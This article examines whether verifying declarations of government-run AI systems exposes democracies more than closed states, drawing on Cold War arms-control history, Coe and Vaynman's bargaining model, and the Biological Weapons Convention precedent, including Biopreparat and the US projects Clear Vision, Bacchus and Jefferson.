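# Unequal transparency of democratic and authoritarian government AI programs under verification

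## The claim that verification exposes democracies more

Government-internal AI means the AI systems that a government builds, adapts or runs for its own use, including those on its classified military and intelligence networks. By May 2026, for example, eight American technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had signed agreements to put their most capable models on the US Defense Department's classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). The department grades those networks by "impact level". The agreements cover two levels, and the lower one, Level 6, holds information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

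If rival governments agreed to tell each other about their internal AI systems, each would submit a declaration, a formal statement of what a state has, does or has given up. Treaties can require declarations. States also exchange them as confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary and carry no enforcement. A yearly exchange of data is one example. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical version for AI, in which the United States and China would each have to announce in advance any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation. A declaration of government-internal AI would also have to cover the models that soldiers and intelligence analysts already use.

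Somebody then has to judge whether the declaration is true. A United Nations handbook, UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying. Some of that information comes from unilateral monitoring, which is done without the watched state's cooperation, through open sources, satellites, interception or spies. The rest comes from cooperative monitoring, in which the state permits inspections, interviews or sensors on its territory. The American–Soviet missile agreements of 1972 relied on unilateral monitoring alone, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). Inspectors gained access to missile bases only with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

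Many countries also have people whose job is to check on their own government. An inspector general works inside an agency, auditing and investigating it with some independence from its head. An audit office, such as the US Government Accountability Office, examines agencies from outside on behalf of the legislature. Legislative committees approve budgets, summon officials and, in some countries, receive classified briefings. Together with the courts, these bodies make up domestic oversight. The claim that verification exposes democracies more is largely the claim that domestic oversight informs foreign governments, even though none of these bodies exists for that purpose.

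### One missing model on each side

Open and closed states are at opposite ends of a scale of how much outsiders can learn about a government without its consent. Suppose an open state and a closed state are rivals that agree to declare every AI model that runs on their classified networks. Each declares ten models but runs eleven, so both have broken the agreement in the same way.

In the open state, an inspector general reviewing software contracts finds the eleventh model, which the government did not declare, and tells a legislative committee. The model becomes public when a member alludes to it at a hearing, an official leaks the report, or a lawsuit involving the contractor produces a filing that mentions it. The rival's embassy reads about it in the newspaper, and the open state has to explain the omission. In the closed state, any auditor who finds the missing model answers to the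 leadership that left it out, and no newspaper would print the finding, so the state's declaration stands.

The story contains four claims, and evidence could support some of them without the others:

1. Domestic institutions expose the open state's government AI, and the rival gets to hear of it.
2. The closed state's government AI stays hidden, even from a rival that is looking for it.
3. Equal declarations therefore bind the two states unequally.
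4. Open societies will therefore refuse to make them.

Verification binds the two governments unequally only if one is exposed and the other can conceal. If the inspector general's report stays secret, or if the open state's spies find the closed state's eleventh model, the two governments are roughly level again. Even an unequal arrangement might not lead the open state to refuse. A government that intends to declare all eleven models has less to fear from its own auditors, and it might accept the arrangement because even a doubtful declaration from the other side gives its intelligence agencies something to check.

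### The claim in 1987 and in 2026

The argument was made about missile treaties before it was applied to AI. In August 1987, a month after Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a global ban on intermediate and shorter-range missiles, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a paper on how to police such a ban. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), which Derek Leebaert prepared for the foundation, held that Moscow could find out what it needed "merely by following the U.S. media, public debate, and congressional hearings," while Washington could not learn about Moscow as easily because of Soviet secrecy and the Soviet habit of breaking treaties.

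That passage conflates the idea that Moscow can see what the Americans do with the idea that an open and adversarial political system forces Washington to keep its word. Dewey offered plenty of evidence of Soviet concealment but no case in which Moscow had caught an American violation by reading newspapers. The paper called for tougher verification, with data exchanges, on-site inspectors and a right to visit suspicious places at short notice. It did not conclude that the United States should stay out of a treaty.

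In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply the argument to AI, relying almost entirely on legal compulsion. They write that China favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. In their account, China's leaders know that American law backs treaties, so any rules "will be obeyed, more or less, in the United States", while the Communist Party will make sure that nobody obeys them in China. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that Washington should reject such agreements and instead deny China the inputs to AI.

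It matters whether a person believes that open states get caught breaking the rules or that they obey them, because the same fact can be good evidence for the first idea and count against the second. One example would be an audit that finds an AI system an American agency had failed to report.

Dodge and Hochberg's main historical evidence is Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. Versailles is an awkward precedent because, as they say, the other parties knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act, so concealment was not the problem. Germany was also a parliamentary republic for most of the years when it was evading the treaty.

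### Krass's two asymmetries

The physicist Allan Krass had given a more careful account two years before the Heritage paper. *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the fact that verification worried Washington much more than Moscow to two asymmetries between the countries. Krass ruled out distrust as the reason because Soviet leaders mistrusted the Americans at least as much as the Americans mistrusted them.

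One was an asymmetry of information. Open Soviet sources contained almost nothing of military use, while American sources contained a great deal: the defense secretary's annual report, the budget, congressional hearings, articles and advertisements in trade journals, newspaper investigations, and leaks from people close to the secrets. Krass acknowledged that much of this material was inaccurate, speculative or politically inspired, and that there was more than any researcher could read. Together, though, these sources gave Soviet intelligence a far fuller picture than American analysts could assemble from Soviet publications.

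The other asymmetry was in who had to be persuaded. Only a handful of people near the top in Moscow had to be satisfied that a treaty was safe, and they could see the intelligence themselves. An American president needed two-thirds of the Senate, and doubters could use the press to make their case. During the talks on the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), senators cited the loss of American listening posts in Iran and Soviet encryption of missile-test data to argue that nobody could verify crucial provisions.

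Krass thought that people exaggerated the information problem and that persuasion was considerably more important. Former CIA director William Colby had said that American intelligence had penetrated Soviet secrecy around weapons and forces. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, had pointed out that the United States would watch Soviet strategic forces with or without a treaty. Spying on a closed society was therefore hard and expensive, but it was mainly a technical problem. Political agreement at home is less durable than a technical solution because it can collapse suddenly.

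Colby and Brown were vouching for a system they had helped to run, so their view calls for some caution. Dewey was much less impressed by it. The Soviet Union had built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because it did not know to look there. American intelligence did eventually find the radar, so on that evidence Soviet secrecy delayed detection but did not prevent it. The value of such a delay depends on what a state is hiding. A radar is still there after 18 months, but in AI the lead changes hands every month, perhaps every week, as Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A model hidden for a year and a half might have served most of its purpose by the time anyone found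 it.

The information asymmetry could well be worse for AI than it was for missiles, which is a more basic reason to doubt that Krass's optimism carries over. Missiles, silos and radars are large objects that sit outdoors, while a model on a classified network is a set of files on servers. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges in its notes that states may be unable to gather intelligence on a rival's efforts inside military facilities, and it looks to whistleblowers for some of that information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cautions that one set of checks would miss large non-public deployments, such as AI systems for disinformation or cyberattack.

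The open side's AI may still be hard to see. Krass mentions a case from SALT II, in which Soviet negotiators worried a great deal about American cruise missiles because the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and satellites cannot show which. Moscow apparently did not feel able to settle the question by reading American hearings and trade journals. The problem is worse with AI models, since the same model can summarise logistics reports and pick targets without looking any different from outside.

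The asymmetry of persuasion has held up better. The American two-thirds rule is still the highest bar to ratification in any democracy, according to Uppsala University (2026), whereas in China delay seems to come from strategic calculation and from bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. Daley expects the same politics around AI, with those who must approve an agreement at home able to cite any remaining uncertainty and demand a stricter standard of proof. Closed states are also divided internally. Early in the SALT talks, Krass notes, Soviet diplomats knew little about their own country's weapons, and the officers in the delegation were reluctant to tell them. A closed state's diplomats could similarly sign a false list of AI models without knowing it was false.

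If Krass was right about persuasion, an open society may reject declarations because it cannot convince enough senators that the other side has only the ten models it declared. This could happen even if the society did not fear exposure of its own undeclared eleventh model, which is the usual explanation. Limiting what each side has to disclose would ease the fear of exposure but make the senators harder to convince.

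### Overseers, the public and the rival

"Exposure" can mean that cleared overseers, the public or a rival state has learned something. Cleared overseers are the inspectors general, auditors and legislators who are allowed to read classified material. The public learns what officials release and what journalists uncover. A rival state has the same public information and adds to it by spying. The claim that verification exposes democracies more depends on information passing from the overseers to the rival, which often does not happen. The US Senate, for example, routinely receives classified briefings on verification, and Moscow and Beijing learn nothing from a briefing that stays classified.

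Public reporting on AI in American classified networks tends to reveal who supplies the models but not how they are used. Vincent quotes Michael, an under secretary, as saying that about 90% of the move away from the company Anthropic's models on classified systems was complete, and that users of Maven, a military data system, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT. This would help a foreign intelligence officer identify the main suppliers and estimate roughly how fast the department can switch between them. But when the department announced its deals for the classified networks, Federal News Network noted that it was not clear how the department would use the tools. Nobody could use reporting of this kind to check a list of ten models.

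Information can also reach a rival before it reaches domestic overseers. The 1972 agreements came with a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials discussed complaints in private. Dewey protested that Congress could not see the commission's records, although the Soviets already had any secrets in them. In the conclusion to SIPRI's *Verification*, Krass accepted that checking on treaties would always involve secrecy, partly because it draws on intelligence and partly because a would-be cheat should not know how good the monitoring is. He still judged that governments had kept far too much from the public.

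Besides informing a rival, publicity hardens positions in a compliance dispute and makes a settlement much more difficult, according to Mayhew and colleagues. They draw this lesson from the INF Treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating. An open state whose omission surfaces in the press may therefore lose the chance to correct its declaration quietly, while a closed state that admits an omission in a private commission keeps that chance.

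Most of the open state's exposure existed before verification. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that states' natural openness varies widely and that verification systems aim to raise it where it is low. Equal inspections would therefore reveal more new information about the closed state than about the open one, and closed states have objected for this reason. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft should photograph each other's territory freely. Krass points out that the United States then had the weapons for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces but lacked good targeting data. The flights would have supplied that data, so Moscow's refusal reflected more than a preference for secrecy. It is an early case of the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also help a rival gain a military advantage. Formal models of monitoring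 start from the same problem.

Openness is a matter of degree and does not follow regime type exactly. A democracy can run programs that only a few legislators know about, and the Pentagon publishes user numbers for GenAI.mil but says little about what its classified models do. Closed states also reveal information inadvertently. Dodge and Hochberg, who consider verification against an adversary nearly impossible, cite a Reuters review of more than fifty tender documents that Chinese buyers had published themselves. In those documents, at least eleven organisations were seeking access to restricted American AI chips through cloud services.

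## What formal theory predicts when one side is easier to watch

States rarely agree to avoid arms races, even though a race costs both sides a great deal and often leaves them about where they started. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because of the transparency–security trade-off, and they build a formal model of bargaining around it. They think the fear of secret cheating is not a sufficient explanation, because a state that wants its rival's confidence can let the rival inspect.

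The model separates unilateral from cooperative monitoring. Open and closed societies differ mainly in how much a rival can learn unilaterally, so varying that parameter shows how openness affects a state's bargaining position.

### The bargain

Two states are arguing over something they could divide, such as territory. One of them, the monitor, worries that the other, the arming state, will build a new weapon. Each round goes as follows:

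1. The monitor either offers a division or takes some costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Costly action ends the game.
2. The arming state chooses whether to open itself to cooperative monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If it accepts, it secretly chooses whether to try to build the weapon. A success becomes public at once, because the state wants to use the weapon as leverage.
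4. If the attempt fails, the monitor may still notice it. The chance of this is higher if the arming state has opened itself to monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman call a state "closed" when it refuses cooperative monitoring. A democracy with a free press can be closed in that sense. The model represents its openness as a society as a high chance that the monitor notices an attempt without any help.

If the two sides make no deal, the arming state arms and stays closed to inspectors. In an online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that it stays closed because inspectors would learn things that would hurt it in a conflict, not because it needs to hide the arming, which everybody in the model already expects. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

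In a deal, the monitor makes more generous offers for as long as it sees no sign of arming. Proposition 2 gives the condition for this to work without cooperative monitoring:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

In words, what the arming state expects to lose by cheating must be at least as large as what it expects to gain. The symbols mean the following:

- δ, between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now.
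- λ is the chance that one attempt to build the weapon succeeds.
- k is the cost of an attempt.
- τ is the chance that the monitor notices an attempt by its own means.
- W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, and so the least it would then accept in a bargain.
- V is what it would get if the monitor caught it and the deal collapsed.
- S is the surplus, the value that a deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict. It is the most that the monitor can offer as a reward for honesty.

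The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side covers the two ways the cheating state loses its reward: the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the weapon, or it fails and the monitor notices. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum workable value of τ the transparency requirement.

The assumption that success is public fits AI less well than it fits missiles. A missile is useless as a threat if nobody knows about it, but a model that helps break a rival's codes is most valuable while the rival is unaware of it. A state that could succeed in secret would keep both the model and the reward, so the monitor would need a higher chance of detection than the formula gives.

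### An example with invented numbers

Let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 2 and W − V = 5. None of these numbers comes from data. The temptation to cheat is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.35. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2 = 0.18 + 1.62τ. The loss outweighs the temptation once τ reaches about 0.105, so the monitor needs roughly a one-in-ten chance of noticing in each round.

Suppose that two states have the same ambitions and technology, but τ is 0.6 for the open state and 0.05 for the closed one. The open state would expect to lose 1.15 by cheating and gain only 0.35, so the monitor can trust it without inspections. The closed state would expect to lose only 0.26 for the same gain, so it would cheat. The monitor knows this and offers it no deal.

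Faster arming raises the minimum τ the monitor needs, to about 0.31 if λ doubles to 0.2. The open state still exceeds this minimum, but by a much smaller margin.

Rivals usually have to worry about each other, so the appendix includes a version of the model in which both can arm. Each state's temptation to cheat is divided by the chance that a round of cheating comes to light, whether through success or detection. A deal is possible only if the two results add up to no more than δS, which is 1.8 here. The open state's figure is 0.55 and the closed state's is 2.41, so they cannot reach a deal. Two open states could, because their total would be only 1.09. The open state cannot make a deal with the closed state possible by exposing itself further, since even perfect visibility would only lower its figure to 0.35, leaving the total far too high.

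A deal becomes barely possible if the closed state's chance of detection rises to 0.2. Even then, the closed state needs about 70% of the surplus to stay honest, because it has more to gain by cheating. Equal promises therefore have unequal effects in this model, though not quite in the way critics of verification usually have in mind, because the state that is harder to watch has to receive more for keeping the same promise.

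### What silence is worth

The chance of detection also determines how much a rival should learn from hearing nothing. Suppose 1,000 open states have each declared their AI models and 200 of them have left one out, so the prior chance of concealment is 20%. With a detection chance of 0.6, 120 omissions come to light in the first round, leaving 80 concealers among the remaining 880 states, or about 9%. Among 1,000 closed states with the same number of omissions but a detection chance of 0.05, only ten come to light, leaving 190 concealers among 990, or about 19%.

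If each round gave an independent chance of detection, a closed state would need about 18 clean rounds to justify as much confidence as an open state would after one. The real number is probably higher, because a program that escaped detection last year is likely to be well hidden this year.

These calculations assume that honest states never look guilty. Coe and Vaynman make the same assumption and note that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, while a high rate would make deals harder to sustain. Open societies may well have a higher rate than closed states that control their newspapers, because a free press sometimes prints stories that turn out to be wrong. If one honest open state in ten faced a false report in the first round, there would be 80 false accusations alongside the 120 true ones.

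### Burden or asset

Openness can be read as a burden, because the closed state can keep an undeclared model in reserve at little risk and the open state cannot. It can also be read as an advantage in negotiation. The rival can work out that hiding a model is riskier for the open state, so it has reason to believe the open state's promise, and it will make concessions in return for a promise it believes.

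Both readings describe the same number, and which one matters more depends largely on what the open government intends. If it plans to declare everything, it gives up an option it was not going to use. Dodge and Hochberg, who say that Americans would obey an AI treaty because their law requires it, count this legal constraint purely as a loss. In the model, the constraint would also give China a reason to offer something in return for an American signature.

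An open state's credibility helps by reassuring its rival, but the open state's legislature wants reassurance about the rival. Coe and Vaynman therefore predict that open states will find it easier to make deals with one another than with closed states. This implies that Washington would find it harder to reach an agreement with Beijing than with another open state.

A value of 0.6 is also generous for government-internal AI. It has to represent the chance that a foreign government learns of one undeclared model on a classified network, and that chance could be low even in a very open society if auditors' findings stay classified. At τ = 0.1, the open state in the example would also fail the test. Its government might consider itself highly exposed while its rival still had no good reason to trust the declaration.

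### Why inspections cost closed states more

If a monitor cannot see enough by itself, the arming state can allow inspections that make cheating easier to detect. The deal then needs enough access to deter cheating, but inspections must not reveal so much that the monitor would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, some level of access would always meet both conditions, however tempting it was to cheat.

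Closed societies usually have more to lose from giving inspectors access. Coe and Vaynman compare two states. One has a free press, and its sites belong to civilian firms that play no part in security. In the other, the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. Inspectors in the first state learn little that isn't already public, but in the second they may discover the condition of the economy, corruption, or dissent within the army.

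Government-internal AI does not fit neatly into either half of that contrast, because an open state can have less to lose from inspection overall and still have a great deal to lose at its most secret sites. A democracy has a free press, but its classified networks belong to the military and intelligence services and hold many secrets besides the models. The CIA faced the same complication in a 1951 estimate described in the appendix. Its analysts expected general background information from mutual inspections to favour the United States, because the Soviet Union was so closed, but thought Moscow would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research.

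### Iraq, the interwar conferences and the INF talks

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three episodes, starting with Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction mainly to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and Washington was supporting his opponents. The worst disputes were over his palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam.

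In 2002, American intelligence agencies had little evidence that Iraq's programmes were still running. They presumed the programmes were running anyway, because Iraq was good at hiding things and they would have expected to find little evidence either way. Iraq was in the position of the closed state in the example, where finding little evidence barely changes anyone's mind. It suffered heavily as a result, which supports the view that being easy to watch can be an asset.

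Britain refused inspections at the conferences between the world wars, even though it was a democracy. The naval treaties needed none, since battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them, but limits on armies and air forces did. The Admiralty warned that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain feared that inspectors would find it weak. Although it had a parliament and a free press, its admirals still believed that foreigners were unaware of what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

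In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about US stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA advised dropping on-site inspections altogether. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access to the inside of missile factories, while the Americans wanted inspectors to stay at the gate. The two sides settled on monitoring one production plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, inspectors could use an X-ray device to distinguish a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 without seeing the SS-25's technical details.

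Soviet political leaders came to believe that the generals were mostly using secrecy to hide disorganisation, and the head of the General Staff indeed objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame". Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that Soviet leaders had earlier feared that transparency would make their own citizens doubt the system. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on who is in charge, and a closed state's objections can weaken without any change in its weapons.

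These cases show convincingly that governments worried about the trade-off, but they are weaker evidence of how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differed in period, weapons and countries, and the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But these were large arms races, where agreement had mostly failed, and the detailed Cold War comparisons cover only two pairs of negotiations. Records of internal Soviet discussions are also hard to obtain. In the INF case, a new leadership in Moscow could have produced both the milder view of inspections and the treaty. None of the tests compares pairs of open states with mixed pairs, so the prediction about open societies is still a conjecture.

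Krass thought that persuading people at home was a bigger obstacle than getting information. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections were safe, governments could accept as many as the most suspicious senator demanded. This reply works well for a senator who would vote for a treaty given enough evidence, but not for one who objects to the limits themselves.

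### Dual-use technology and the "dead zone"

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate each technology on how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is deeply integrated, a closer look also reveals a lot of unrelated information. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail where both problems are present, a combination they call the "dead zone".

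They applied the scheme to 24 weapon technologies, splitting some into periods as the technology changed, which made 29 cases. Five cases fell into the dead zone, including drones, cyber weapons and space technology after 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. Nuclear technology did better, even though civilian and military plants can look identical, because it is isolated from most other activities, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about, for example, a country's tanks.

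The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons bear on whether openness makes promises believable. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for limits on the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. The shuttle was a civilian programme in an open society, but that did not settle what it was for, and negotiators had faced the same problem with cruise missiles in the SALT II talks.

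Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges" because any signs of a system's purpose would lie deep in its code, and states would not show rivals algorithms they also use elsewhere. They suggest regulating how states use such technology rather than whether they possess it.

This forecast goes some way beyond their data. They left out technologies that only enhance other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology, so none of their cases is a close match. They also study limits on arms, whereas a declaration might only require a list. If the list had to include every model on a classified network, nobody would need to distinguish military uses from civilian ones. Somebody would still have to check what was on the network, and integration causes the most difficulty at that step unless technical methods can confirm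 the list without exposing the work around it. Both kinds of state would face this problem, which narrows the difference between them.

### Does oversight make a democracy easier to watch?

The model gives each state a fixed chance of detection. In practice, that chance depends on which institutions can investigate a government and how soon their findings become public. In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) found that democracies with a free press, legislative powers of investigation and freedom-of-information laws that cover national security were more likely to win international disputes than democracies without effective oversight. Colaresi argues that the best arrangement combines competitive elections with institutions that reveal classified information after the event.

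This counts against the idea that oversight is only a handicap. It does not show that oversight makes promises to rivals more believable, because Colaresi studied disputes rather than agreements and compared democracies only with one another. Also, a disclosure five years later may deter a government that cares about its reputation, but it will not help a rival check this year's declaration.

It is also uncertain whether retrospective oversight helps democracies keep secrets in the meantime. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) noted that nobody had yet shown empirically that democracies with stronger oversight of this kind could act more secretly, and set out to examine the question using data on private military mobilisations. If stronger oversight does allow more secrecy, a country could have strong auditors and still face a low chance of detection by foreigners.

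Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord are more pessimistic about openness. In a 1999 article, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they studied seven crises in which neither side wanted war, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Four of them still led to war, and transparency often made matters worse. Before the 1967 war, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had access to so much Israeli political argument that he could find support for whatever he already believed. This is another example of the false-alarm problem, and it suggests that having a lot of information does not guarantee a high chance of detecting the truth.

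Their evidence applies only partly to declarations. Their definition of transparency, quoted in Comor's (2002) review of *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*, covers information about "preferences, intentions, and capabilities". Nasser was trying to judge intentions, and a noisy press is a poor guide to those. A single reliable document could answer a narrower question, such as whether a twelfth model is running on a network that should hold eleven. In a later essay, Lord wrote that transparency is good for international politics on balance.

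Such a document is much more likely to appear in some democracies than in others. Baum and Potter argue in *War and Democratic Constraint* that citizens can hold leaders to account over foreign policy only if they have a strong opposition to blow the whistle and a robust press to report it. The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) reports that military oversight varies widely within both parliamentary and presidential systems, depending on which bodies are responsible and how far the executive controls them. Helga Hernes, who once headed Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, observes that committees overseeing the secret services rarely concern themselves with foreign policy and concentrate on surveillance of their own citizens. Such committees would be more likely to find an undeclared AI system that reads citizens' messages than one that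 picks targets abroad, though a rival would most want to know about the targeting system.

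## What earlier declarations between open and closed states show

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments report every year on laboratories and research that no inspector visits. The Soviet Union and the United States both left secret work out of their reports, which makes the convention the closest precedent for an unverified list of government AI models. The Soviet Union omitted a germ weapons industry that plainly violated the treaty. The United States omitted a handful of research projects that it called defensive, and experts disagreed about whether one of them was legal.

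### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire weapons that use bacteria, viruses or toxins. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators deleted the two provisions when they settled the final wording, so both the open and the closed superpower agreed to drop inspections.

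A party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. The treaty has a support unit with four staff at the UN in Geneva, but no international organisation to implement it.

In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange information once a year, and in 1991 they expanded the forms. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), a state's return covers its high-security laboratories, its biodefence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, publications, relevant laws, vaccine factories, and any past offensive or defensive programme. A state with no changes to report can tick a box marked "nothing new to declare".

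These returns are confidence-building measures. Governments still disagree about whether filing them is mandatory, and nobody checks the contents. At a meeting in August 2025, the head of the support unit reminded delegates that the returns "are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed for judging compliance (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). They are still formal statements of what a state has and does, so they count as declarations in the broader sense that matters for AI.

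### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's offensive germ programme. Leitenberg describes its main parts as facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and a new organisation called Biopreparat, which was civilian in name only. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven of the plants were ready for wartime production, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems.

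The West long suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed roughly a hundred civilians, and by January 1984 the US government was telling Congress that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. But Western governments learned the programme's full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

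The first was Vladimir Pasechnik, whom the University of Maryland (2019) identifies as the director of one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes. He defected while attending a scientific conference in October 1989, when the treaty had been in force for more than 14 years, and British and American officials debriefed him. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that he gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of Biopreparat's activities.

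Defectors can describe things that satellites can't photograph, but they know only what their government let them know. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about decisions at the top. The documents behind those decisions are still secret. Insiders who don't know their government's treaty commitments also can't report that it is violating them. Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he did not realise his work violated the treaty, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

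A defector's testimony about the Soviet biological weapons programme did not settle the matter either. In March 1990 the United States and Britain made a joint diplomatic protest in private, and over the following year or so their leaders and diplomats raised the subject as many as fifteen times. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Leitenberg adds that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, so Gorbachev may not have known exactly what he was denying.

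In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, under American pressure, publicly admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued until March of that year. Russia then signed a statement with the United States and Britain promising access to its military biological facilities, but Russian negotiators stalled the follow-up talks until they ended in 1996. Western aid programmes gained access to the civilian and agricultural sites by paying to convert them to other work, but Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

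Russia's annual declarations have revealed little more. In its yearly report on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements, the U.S. State Department (2025) judges that Russia has only partly acknowledged the Soviet programme. Russia has consistently answered "nothing new to declare" on current biodefence research and has never mentioned any of its Defence Ministry sites. Zilinskas notes that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have gone back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive.

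The State Department goes further and says that Russia has an offensive programme today. This is a rival government's judgment, and the public version of the report shows little of the evidence. Leitenberg, who drew on interviews and archives, wrote that there was no way to know what was happening in the closed laboratories. Defectors revealed past Soviet work, but they could not reveal work that began after they left.

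The case also bears on Coe and Vaynman's model, which implies that openness is an asset in negotiation. President Nixon publicly renounced germ weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union expanded its own programme anyway. But the model concerns bargains, and Nixon acted unilaterally, so the Soviet Union had no reward to lose by cheating.

The United States also sent the Soviets conflicting messages about its policy. After Nixon's announcement, a US disinformation operation used a double agent to tell them that the offensive programme was secretly continuing, and officials did not end the operation until mid-1971. Leitenberg doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision. He also finds that Soviet intelligence located no such programme in the following two decades. The US Defense Department had also carelessly published technical details of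 its germ munitions, which Soviet designers apparently copied. American openness thus gave Moscow useful weapons data but did not make it easy to confirm that the weapons were gone.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001, the New York Times revealed that the United States had been conducting secret biological research of its own. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, relied heavily on current and former officials and described three projects:

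- **Clear Vision** was a CIA project that began in 1997. The agency feared that somebody was selling a Soviet "bomblet", a small bomb that releases germs as a fine mist. Its spies failed to obtain one, so it built a replica without a fuse and had a contractor, Battelle, test how well the device would spread its contents.
- **Bacchus** was a small germ factory that Pentagon experts assembled in the Nevada desert from commercially available parts, to find out how easily terrorists could do the same. It produced only harmless substitutes for real germs.
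- **Jefferson** was a wider Pentagon effort to track biological threats, and it included a plan to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered. The strain had defeated Russia's own vaccine in hamsters, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether it would defeat the American one. Russia had repeatedly promised a sample but never sent it.

The Pentagon said at the time that it had not yet made the anthrax and would not start until lawyers and other agencies had reviewed the plan (Brugger 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*).

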